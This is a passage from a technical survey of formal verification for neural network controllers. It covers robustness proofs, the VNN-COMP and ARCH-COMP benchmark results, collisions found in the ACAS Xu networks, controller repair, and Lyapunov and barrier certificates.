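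Proofs at sampled points leave most of the input space uncovered. If a network has five inputs that each run from 0 to 1, a proof with a radius of 0.05 covers a box with sides of 0.1, which is 1/100,000 of the space. Covering the whole space would take at least 100,000 such proofs, which is a lot of work but feasible. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs and a radius of 8/255, a common choice in research, the number of boxes has more than 3,600 digits.

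A radius also doesn't show whether the action is right. If a controller turns towards the intruder at x, a large radius proves that it does the same everywhere nearby. Image researchers therefore count only the test images that a network classifies correctly throughout the radius. One image classifier in the 2026 competition is right on 57% of test images, but provably right throughout a radius of 8/255 on only 35%.

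One could instead require robustness everywhere, so that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, their outputs differ by at most ε. Katz and colleagues encoded this by placing two copies of a network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region. They managed it only for small networks.

### Noisy observations and total reward

Reinforcement learning often produces a controller that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If its sensors may be wrong by up to some amount, bound propagation can give a range for each estimate. Suppose the estimate for braking is between 6 and 8, and the estimate for coasting is between 3 and 5. The controller will choose braking over coasting for any sensor error up to that amount, so braking is certified. If the range for coasting were 3 to 7, an error might change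 the decision, so braking would not be certified.

A changed decision doesn't always do much harm, though, so some researchers bound the total reward instead. For example, a task might have three moves in a simulator with no randomness. The first move is certified and earns 5. At the second, sensor error could change whether the controller picks an action that earns 4 or one that earns 1. The third move is certified either way, and earns 3 after the better action or 5 after the worse one. The possible totals are 12 and 11, so the controller is guaranteed at least 11.

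The CROP framework, which Fan Wu and colleagues presented in 2022, certifies individual actions and lower bounds on total reward. One of its algorithms searches a tree of this sort. CROP averages the controller's estimates over random noise instead of using linear bounds, so its certificates apply to the averaged controller. Because the certificates rely on sampling, they hold with high probability, not certainty.

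The number of paths in the tree search grows exponentially with the number of uncertain decisions, so twenty decisions with two options each give about a million paths. The guarantee covers only the starting state and number of steps searched, and it depends on the simulator just as a closed-loop proof depends on its plant model. A high reward is good evidence of safety only if the reward function heavily penalises everything dangerous.

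### Controllers for network traffic

Some learned controllers manage computer systems instead of vehicles. whiRL, a verification platform that Guy Katz and three co-authors published in 2021, checks controllers for internet congestion, video streaming and the scheduling of jobs on computer clusters. For example, a congestion controller should not keep its sending rate low forever when delays are short and no data is being lost. This requirement covers a series of decisions, so whiRL can link several copies of the network together, one for each step. It proved that the controllers met some requirements and found counterexamples to others.

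NN4Sys, a related VNN-COMP benchmark, includes networks that choose the quality of streamed video and networks that make estimates for databases. Some of its properties limit the size of an error, and others require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. A network that broke this rule might lower the picture quality because the connection had improved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, while the next best tool proved 120.

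The benchmark uses networks and properties that were adapted to suit the tools. In one of the database applications, several networks are arranged in a tree, and the output of one determines which runs next. The tools could not handle that switch, so the benchmark replaces the tree with a single larger network, and the proofs are about that network.

### The state of the art

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in its extended track. The 2026 competition, whose results were announced in July, had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

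| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Questions settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came close to beating a tool that rests on years of research. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT (a count that includes missing or invalid counterexamples). That is a good sign but not a guarantee. The organisers usually don't know the true answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

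On the benchmarks that involve controllers, the best tools have run out of questions:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises an aircraft when to turn | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 (2026) |
| cersyve | Combines a controller, its plant and a safety certificate | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 (2026) |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 (2025) |
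| NN4Sys | Chooses video quality or makes database estimates | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 (2025) |

Questions count as "settled" if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. On ACAS Xu, three tools each proved 139 properties and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had taken more than two and a half hours per network, on average, to prove property 1. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. Not all 47 refutations are faults. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues left out. For property 3, the networks they left out are for aircraft whose last advice was "clear of conflict" and that are at least a minute from reaching the same altitude. "Clear of conflict" may be good advice in those cases.

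The taxiing network in LinearizeNN, with 203,000 parameters, is the largest clear example of a verified controller in these results. NN4Sys goes up to 37 million parameters, but that range covers database networks as well as video controllers. The LinearizeNN count includes an image generator that stands in for the camera, so the controller itself is smaller. The generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings, into a picture for the controller to read. The proofs therefore cover only pictures that the generator can produce. They show that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler model, but not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

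The largest image classifier in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about 680 times as many. α,β-CROWN must have settled at least one of the 18 questions about VGG-16, by proof or counterexample, because its total score was above 2,300, the most it could have earned with a zero on any benchmark. The evidence is more direct for classifiers with a few million parameters. On two networks that classify small colour photographs, the larger with 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 robustness properties and refuted 33.

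A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel change, so most of the network behaves almost exactly as it does on the original picture. Property 7 for ACAS Xu covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and every heading, and Reluplex could not settle it for a network with 300 neurons. The cersyve questions go further and cover the entire state space of a control task, within fixed bounds, for networks with at most about 4,000 parameters.

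## What has been proved about a controller acting on a physical system over time?

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice. A collision results from a series of advisories, with both aircraft moving in between, so proving that none can happen requires analyzing the network together with the physical system it controls. The usual method is reachability analysis, which was also used for the 5-second cruise control proofs.

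### One control step at a time

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, write the method out as an algorithm, for a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. Take the set of possible states and bound the commands that the network could give for any of them.
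2. Move the whole set forward through the plant's equations, under all of those commands, until the network next reads the state.
3. Check that no state along the way is unsafe.
4. Repeat with the new set until the horizon.

Step 1 is an open-loop problem, and tools usually solve it with linear bounds. Step 2 needs care because the plant moves continuously and something could go wrong between two readings. Tools therefore divide each control interval into shorter steps and enclose every state the plant could reach during each one.

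The cruise control proof needs 50 rounds, one for every tenth of a second. Each round starts from the set of states that the previous round produced, including any that the car could not actually reach.

### How small errors grow

A one-line system shows how bad this can get. Let x be the state, x′ the state one step later, and u the command:

x′ = x + 0.5u, with u = −x

The controller halves the state at every step. If x starts between 0.8 and 1, the command is between −1 and −0.8, so 0.5u is between −0.5 and −0.4. A tool that adds the bounds on x and 0.5u gets [0.3, 0.6] for the next state, although the true range is [0.4, 0.5].

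| Step | True range | Range from adding bounds | Width of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 1] | 0.2 |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.25] | [0, 0.45] | 0.45 |
| 5 | [0.025, 0.031] | [−0.73, 0.79] | 1.5 |
| 10 | [0.0008, 0.001] | [−5.77, 5.77] | 11.5 |

The computed width grows by half at every step, while the true width shrinks by half. As in the two-neuron example, the error arises because the calculation treats x and u as unrelated, so it includes cases that pair a high state with the command for a low one.

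The remedy is to give the uncertainty a name and keep track of it. Write x = 0.9 + 0.1α, where α can be anything from −1 to 1. Then u = −0.9 − 0.1α, and

x′ = 0.9 + 0.1α − 0.45 − 0.05α = 0.45 + 0.05α

which is exactly [0.4, 0.5]. A set written in this way, as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, is called a zonotope.

A real network is not exactly linear, so its bounds leave a gap. If the command is only known to lie within 0.01 of −x, the tool adds a second symbol for the unknown part, giving x′ = 0.45 + 0.05α + 0.005β. If every step has a gap of that size and adds a new symbol, the width after ten steps is about 0.02, which is a hundred times the true width but still far smaller than 11.5. Because the number of symbols keeps growing, tools merge some of them from time to time and lose part of the dependence.

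Losing this information can lead to large overestimates when a system has several state variables. If the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. A tool that draws such a box after every step ends up with 1,024 times the true area after ten steps, even though the real set never grew. This overestimation is called the wrapping effect.

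In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared two methods on a simulated rover that a neural network steers past an obstacle. One, NNV, drew a box around the set of states the rover could reach at each step. The other worked out, on a grid of states, which ones can lead to a collision. NNV's set of dangerous states was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for two and a half seconds. However, the grid method is approximate between grid points, and with 100 points per variable it needs a million points for the rover's three state variables and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor's twelve.

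Linear functions are not enough for plants with nonlinear equations. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x is x − x³/6 with an error of at most 0.0003. The polynomial keeps the dependence on x, and only the small error is treated as independent of x. Shen and Chou point out that some earlier tools used Taylor models for the plant but converted them to plain intervals before passing them to the network. Their tool keeps the linear part of the polynomial throughout.

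Taylor polynomials are accurate near one point but may be useless across a wide set. The series for 1/(1 + x²) around zero is 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, and it diverges once x exceeds 1, so adding terms makes the bound worse. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole range. On an oscillator with a damping term of this form, the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100, and the verdict was unknown. With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, the analysis completed all 100 steps and proved the specification.

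That oscillator has no neural controller. On systems that have one, the largest provable initial set grew by between 5% (cruise control) and 67% (a cart with a rotating arm). The proofs also cover only a step-by-step numerical approximation of the plant, and extending them to its continuous motion would require a further error bound at each step.

### Twelve benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, the competition that supplied the cruise control example, is the best single record of what closed-loop tools can do. The organisers run every tool on the same hardware and deliberately don't rank them. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results, in which four tools attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. In the table, "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the numbers in brackets are how many tools reached each verdict.

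| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Initial set | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | Gap of 79–100 m, each speed within a 0.2 m/s range | 5 s | Verified (4) |
| TORA (cart with rotating arm) | 4 | Three networks, two of them 3 × 20 | Ranges of 0.1, or 0.02–0.03 | 20 s, or 5 s | Stays in bounds: verified (3). Reaches target: verified (4) |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | Ranges of 0.01–0.05 | 10 s | Verified (3) |
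| VerticalCAS | 3, plus last advice | Nine networks, each 5 × 20 | Altitudes 129–133 ft apart, four descent rates | 10 s | 3 cases verified, 5 falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Up to 1,000 neurons | Angle 1–1.175, angular velocity 0–0.2 | 1 s | Sampled control: verified (3). Continuous control: falsified (1) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Two networks, up to 1,000 neurons | All variables 1–1.3 | 1 s, or 0.4 s | First: verified (2), unknown (1). Second: falsified (3) |
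| Airplane | 12 | Up to 1,000 neurons | Three velocities and three angles, each 0–1 | 2 s | Falsified (3) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Ranges of 0.01 | 3 s | Verified (3) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Positions and velocities within ±0.4 | 5 s | Verified (2), unknown (1) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 70–106 m away on each axis, velocities within ±0.28 m/s | 40 s | Unknown (2) |
| Navigation | 4 | Two networks, each 2 × 64 | Position within a 0.2 × 0.2 square | 6 s | Standard: verified (2). Robust: verified (4) |
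| CartPole | 4 | Up to 1,000 neurons | Position and angle within ±0.1, their velocities within ±0.05 | 10 s | Verified only for a smaller set (1) |

None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Tools in the open-loop competition handle far larger networks. The time horizons are also short, and the longest one proved for a benchmark's full initial set is 20 seconds.

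For the airplane, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each needed less than seven seconds to find a run that violates the specification. CORA and JuliaReach then used reachability analysis to enclose the failing run, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors and might show a violation that isn't there.

Proofs are harder to get for a controller acting over time, and the quadrotor's is probably the most impressive in the table. The quadrotor starts anywhere within 0.4 metres of a reference point in each direction, with velocities of up to 0.4 metres per second, and must bring its height to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within 5 seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six position and velocity ranges was a hundredth as wide, so its proof covers a trillionth of the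 original set by volume. The specification concerns only height, so meeting it does not rule out the quadrotor drifting sideways into a wall.

In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole. The physical system is small, but the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds of motion must cover 500 control steps. CORA completed this proof after shrinking every range in the set of starting states to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of that set's original volume.

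No tool has verified spacecraft docking on its full initial set. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this speed limit being nonlinear. The initial speeds can also be very close to the limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the set allows speeds up to 0.396, so an over-approximation of 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did verify the benchmark with the initial velocities halved, which leaves a much wider margin.

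VerticalCAS is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The benchmark starts 25 seconds before two aircraft's paths cross, with one about 130 feet above the other and descending towards its altitude. It requires the vertical separation to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

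The specification allows the pilot several accelerations for most kinds of advice. The tools modeled only a pilot who always picks the middle one, or one who always picks the worst, which brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle choice, they verified the two slower descents (19.5 and 22.5 feet per second) and falsified the two faster ones. With the worst choice, they verified only the slowest descent.

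The ten seconds end 15 seconds before the paths cross. In a falsified case, the aircraft are at similar altitudes but still well apart, and a verified case does not cover the crossing, which matters most. The benchmark is a fair test of the tools, but a safety case could not use its proofs as evidence that the aircraft will miss each other.

The 2026 verdicts are also almost the same as the 2025 ones for the four tools that took part in both years. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks, which had been carried over from 2024. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The similarity in verdicts is only weak evidence that the field has stalled, because most of the benchmarks already had a verdict and there was little left to gain. Sasaki and colleagues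 suggest larger networks and more complicated plants for future years.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart, but instead found collisions, usually within a minute of starting the search.

Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The networks give new advice once a second. A collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

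Most reachability tools work forwards from the initial set, but Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to a network. This turns the hard problem of bounding a network over a region into the easy one of running it on a finite list of inputs. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advice, and whether the aircraft are level or converging in altitude. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
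2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where they would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, in which case this set is unreachable, or until the aircraft are out of range, in which case there is a complete path to a collision.

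A path found this way is a failure of the rounded system, but the original system may not fail on it. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path on the original networks and used a finer grid if the collision disappeared. They prove that continued refinement eventually either finds a real collision or shows that the rounded system is safe.

In one of the collisions, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft, which begins to turn at once but can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In another, more worrying collision, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the collision avoidance system.

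A third takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, though the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

None of this contradicts the open-loop proofs. Property 3, for example, guarantees advice to turn when an intruder is close ahead, but not that the next advice will be consistent with it or that earlier advice didn't create the danger. Proving many more properties of this kind would not rule out collisions, because none of them includes the equations for how the aircraft move.

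Random simulation would have found some of the failures but missed the more unusual ones. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. With the aircraft converging in altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or roughly one collision in 21 million encounters. The fastest aircraft to collide in these converging encounters was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

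The search also produced a proof that if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system is safe against an intruder at any speed from 0 to 1,200. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It applies only to networks with rounded inputs, but engineers could build these by adding the rounding step. A more serious limitation is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could fly through the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but the sets would be larger.

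These results concern an early prototype of the networks. They don't show whether the lookup table the networks were meant to replace has the same faults.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

How hard a controller is to verify depends on how it was trained as well as on its size. The navigation benchmark has two networks with the same number of layers and neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which encourages it to treat nearby states alike. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

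Shen and Chou build verification into training more directly. At each training step, their tool computes the reachable sets and adds a penalty for their size, so the network learns to do its task while keeping the sets small. The method needs a reachability tool that is fast and can calculate how a small change to the network changes the sets. In tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, the sets became much smaller and performance fell only slightly.

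Long horizons remained a problem. On quadrotor flights up to five times as long as in the main tests, 42% of the runs ended with sets of infinite size. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

The number of state variables that reachability tools can handle has also grown. Shen and Chou took about 0.2 seconds to analyse two seconds of flight for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total. The computed ranges for the quadrotors' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations can only underestimate the true ranges, so the computed ranges were on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones. The computed ranges were looser for a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables, even after the tool had split the set of initial states into 512 pieces.

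### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Fixing a controller that fails verification may mean changing an action well before the failure. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop, and has a controller that acts every half second. The analysis finds the crash at the last step, when the car is 3 metres from the wall. Braking there or one step earlier, at 8 metres, is too late, so the controller must be changed to brake by the step before that, at 13 metres.

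*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, which automates this search. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO runs a forward reachability analysis until some set of states leads to a failure. It then looks for a different action that avoids the failure. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again with a longer sequence of actions.

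Repairs for different failures can conflict when they need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The forward analysis then resumes from the first step that the changes affect.

ReachECO's search always ends, and any controller it returns has passed verification. Under certain assumptions, ReachECO also finds a repair whenever there is one that uses only actions included in the search and that the over-approximation is tight enough to verify.

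ReachECO repaired all five cruise control networks, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Repair was much faster when the method was given a list of the states that make a crash unavoidable. For a smaller set of initial states, a repair took 3 seconds with this list and 163 seconds when the method neither started with the list nor built it up during the repair. For comparison, the researchers gave the original controllers 200,000 more steps of training aimed at safety, without a verifier. None of the resulting controllers avoided every collision, even in simulation.

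The method also certified three spacecraft docking controllers as safe all the way to docking. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. This doesn't solve the ARCH-COMP docking benchmark, which requires a proof about a particular conventional network. ReachECO's controllers are digital circuits that the researchers trained themselves. They chose this type partly because a repair can change one cell without affecting any other, whereas changing a weight in an ordinary neural network may alter its behaviour almost anywhere.

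In the last experiment, a car had to drive around an obstacle. The original controller made no mistakes in 1,000 simulated drives, but verification failed after three steps. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the simulated drives rarely entered. The researchers can't tell whether those cells contained rare faults that the simulations missed or no faults.

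## What has been proved without a time limit?

A reachability proof covers only the time up to its horizon. Another kind of proof covers a single step from every state in a region. If no step leads out of the region, a system that starts inside it stays there forever.

### One step, checked everywhere

Let x be the state and x′ the state one step later, with

x′ = 1.2x + u

The aim is to bring x to 0. Left alone, x grows by 20% at every step. The controller asks for u = −0.7x, but the motor can only deliver commands from −0.5 to 0.5, so anything outside that range becomes −0.5 or 0.5. A ReLU network with two neurons computes exactly this function:

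u = ReLU(0.5 − 0.7x) − ReLU(−0.7x − 0.5) − 0.5

Near 0, the motor delivers the full command, so x′ = 0.5x. The motor reaches its limit when |x| is about 0.71. For positive x above that, x′ = 1.2x − 0.5, which is less than x only when x is below 2.5. Negative states behave the same way with the signs reversed.

Now let V(x) = x². V falls at every step that starts from a nonzero |x| below 2.5, and it doesn't fall from any other state. So if |x| is below 2.5, it is still below 2.5 after one step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The interval is therefore invariant, and the proof only had to consider one step from each state. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise explain that their verifier can ignore time because it has already considered every state the system could be in.

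V is an example of a Lyapunov function. For a target state x*, the usual conditions are

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The third condition also gives a rate of convergence. For starts with |x| up to 2, the example loses at least 5% of x per step, so V falls by at least 9.75%. The states from which a system converges to its target make up its region of attraction. Here that region is |x| < 2.5, and V happens to find all of it. For most systems, a proof covers only part.

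A barrier function proves safety without convergence. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in the unsafe ones. For a plant that moves continuously, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition as

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive α. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as it does so, and it never crosses. The cruise control invariant 2Bp ≥ v² fits this pattern, with h = 2Bp − v². Under full braking h stays constant, so a car that can just stop in time remains able to.

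### The same controller on a slightly different plant

Suppose that the real plant is 10% more unstable than the model, so that x grows by 32% per step instead of 20%. The controller is the same, and so is the starting state, 2.0:

| Step | x if x′ = 1.2x + u | x if x′ = 1.32x + u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 8.59 |

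V now falls only for |x| below 0.5/0.32 = 1.5625. The proof that the system is stable when started at 2.0 is still correct for the original plant, but the new plant diverges when started there.

An engineer who doubted the growth factor of 1.2 could have proved stability for every factor from 1.2 to 1.32 at once, but over a smaller region, |x| < 1.5625. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a similar condition for unknown disturbances of limited size. If a disturbance pushes x by up to 0.1 at every step of the original system, the region shrinks to |x| < 2, and x settles within 0.2 of the target instead of exactly on it. So a certificate can allow for uncertainty about the plant only if that uncertainty was included in the condition beforehand.

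A proof with no time limit also assumes that the equations describing the system hold with no time limit, but motors weaken and loads change. A safety case that uses such a proof therefore still needs an end date, which must be based on knowledge of wear and maintenance. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses the related problem of how much of a guarantee still holds when the system changes.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

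For a pendulum or a quadrotor, it is hard to guess a good V by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to be V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller, which engineers can calculate from the plant's behaviour near the target.
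2. Train V to fall under that controller, with a penalty at each sampled state where it doesn't.
3. Train both networks together. Every ten rounds, search for counterexamples by moving sampled states in whatever direction makes V rise most, and add them to the training data.
4. Run a verifier on the finished pair. If it finds violations, add them to the data and return to step 3.

The search in step 3 is fast but can miss a violation, so only step 4 provides the proof. In step 4, the tool treats the controller, the plant's equations and two copies of V as one large function, V(x′) − V(x), and must show that this function is negative throughout a box of states. This has the same form as an open-loop problem. Recent work often uses α,β-CROWN, which applies the same bound propagation and splitting here as it does to single networks.

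It is not quite enough for V to fall throughout the box, because the state could still leave the box. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) therefore check that for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least some level ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and x′ is still in the box. The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then kept only the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the box is a square and the level sets are circles. The older method proves stability for the inscribed circle, which covers 79% of the square, while the new one proves it for the whole square.

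### Early results and their mistakes

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, did much to establish this loop of training and counterexamples. They applied it to a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering ducted fan with six state variables and a balancing robot with two links. For the pendulum, they reported a valid V within a distance of 6 from the target, while an older method based on polynomials gave an ellipse 1.75 across at its widest. Their controllers were almost always linear, so they used neural networks mainly for the certificates. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both controllers and certificates.

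*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) later pointed out that Chang and colleagues' convergence guarantee is unsound. At the target, a controller must give exactly the command that holds the system there. Chang and colleagues did not enforce this, so the target might not be a resting point. Their search for counterexamples would have missed the problem because it excluded a small ball around the target.

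A second error concerned a simplified vertical take-off aircraft, known as PVTOL, which also has six state variables. Wu and colleagues reported a verified controller for it in 2023, but Yang and colleagues found that the verification code had skipped parts of the box. When they corrected the code, the method failed on this system. Both errors were in matching the conditions of Lyapunov's theorem to what the code checked, not in the theorem itself. This is a good reason for a safety case to include evidence that the verification software is correct.

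Proofs still commonly leave out a ball around the target. Close to the target, V falls by so little that the computed bounds are too loose to show that it falls at all. In the one-variable example the fall is 0.75x², which at x = 0.001 is less than a millionth. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood, and acknowledge that their proofs therefore don't establish convergence all the way to the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes this gap for an iron ball held in the air by a magnet. The solver dReal checks the Lyapunov conditions over the wider region, and a standard test for linear systems covers the states closest to the target.

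### How large are the systems?

Shi and colleagues tested their method on largely the same plants as Yang and colleagues, so comparing the results shows how fast the field has moved. The table gives each proved region as a share of the box of states that Shi and colleagues used.

| System | Variables in the proof | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 42%, 33 seconds | 88%, 1.8 seconds |
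| Pendulum, controller sees only the angle | 4 | 27%, 94 seconds | 52%, 5.3 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 8%, 2.7 seconds |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | 0.9%, 16 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 hours | 1.0%, 49 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.1%, 0.8 hours |

The small percentages look worse than they are, because a region's share of the volume can shrink quickly as dimensions are added. A ball that just fits inside a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 8% in six. The quadrotor's 1.0% has the same volume as a six-dimensional box with sides 46% as long as the original's, so it is still a useful range of starting states.

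Shi and colleagues achieved this improvement by using the verifier's bounds during training. Their method covers the box with small pieces, penalises the networks wherever the bound on a piece is too loose, and splits the difficult pieces further. For the planar quadrotor, the number of pieces grew from 46,336 to 29 million. The final verification starts from these pieces instead of the whole box. With lidar, it still had to examine 2.7 billion pieces, but a run that started from the whole box had not finished after 12 hours.

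In the two systems with limited sensing, the controller never receives the full state. The quadrotor has only six distance readings from its lidar, and another neural network estimates the state from them. Yang and colleagues add the estimation errors to the state variables, so the proof covers wrong estimates too. They assume that all the uncertainty is in the initial state and that the readings contain no noise.

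The figures for the strong pendulum overstate how well the method works. Its motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The box also runs from −12 to 12 radians, almost two full turns each way, so it counts most positions several times. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report a proved area of 1,511 for the same pendulum, using a box that extends to 28 radians. Yang and colleagues' pendulum with limited sensing is a much better test, because its motor can exert only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal.

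A more elaborate certificate doesn't always give a larger region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several neural networks for V with a plain quadratic function, on a vehicle that follows a circular path. After they extended the proofs beyond the training region, the quadratic's region was on average 2.3 times as large as the best network's.

All the proofs in the table concern plants that move in discrete steps. For continuous motion, the verifier has to bound the slope of V multiplied by the plant's velocity, and products are hard to bound with straight lines. Li and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to bound these products. On a two-variable oscillator, the extended verifier took 4 seconds, while dReal took almost 11 hours. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that dReal ran for over an hour without an answer in two of four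 trials on a pendulum.

With more variables, Li and colleagues' proofs became slow and then impossible:

- For a cart and pole (four variables), the proof took 21 hours.
- For a planar quadrotor (six variables), they proved only that it stays within a certain region, which took 58 hours. Since a continuous path can't jump, it was enough to show that V falls in a very thin band around the region.
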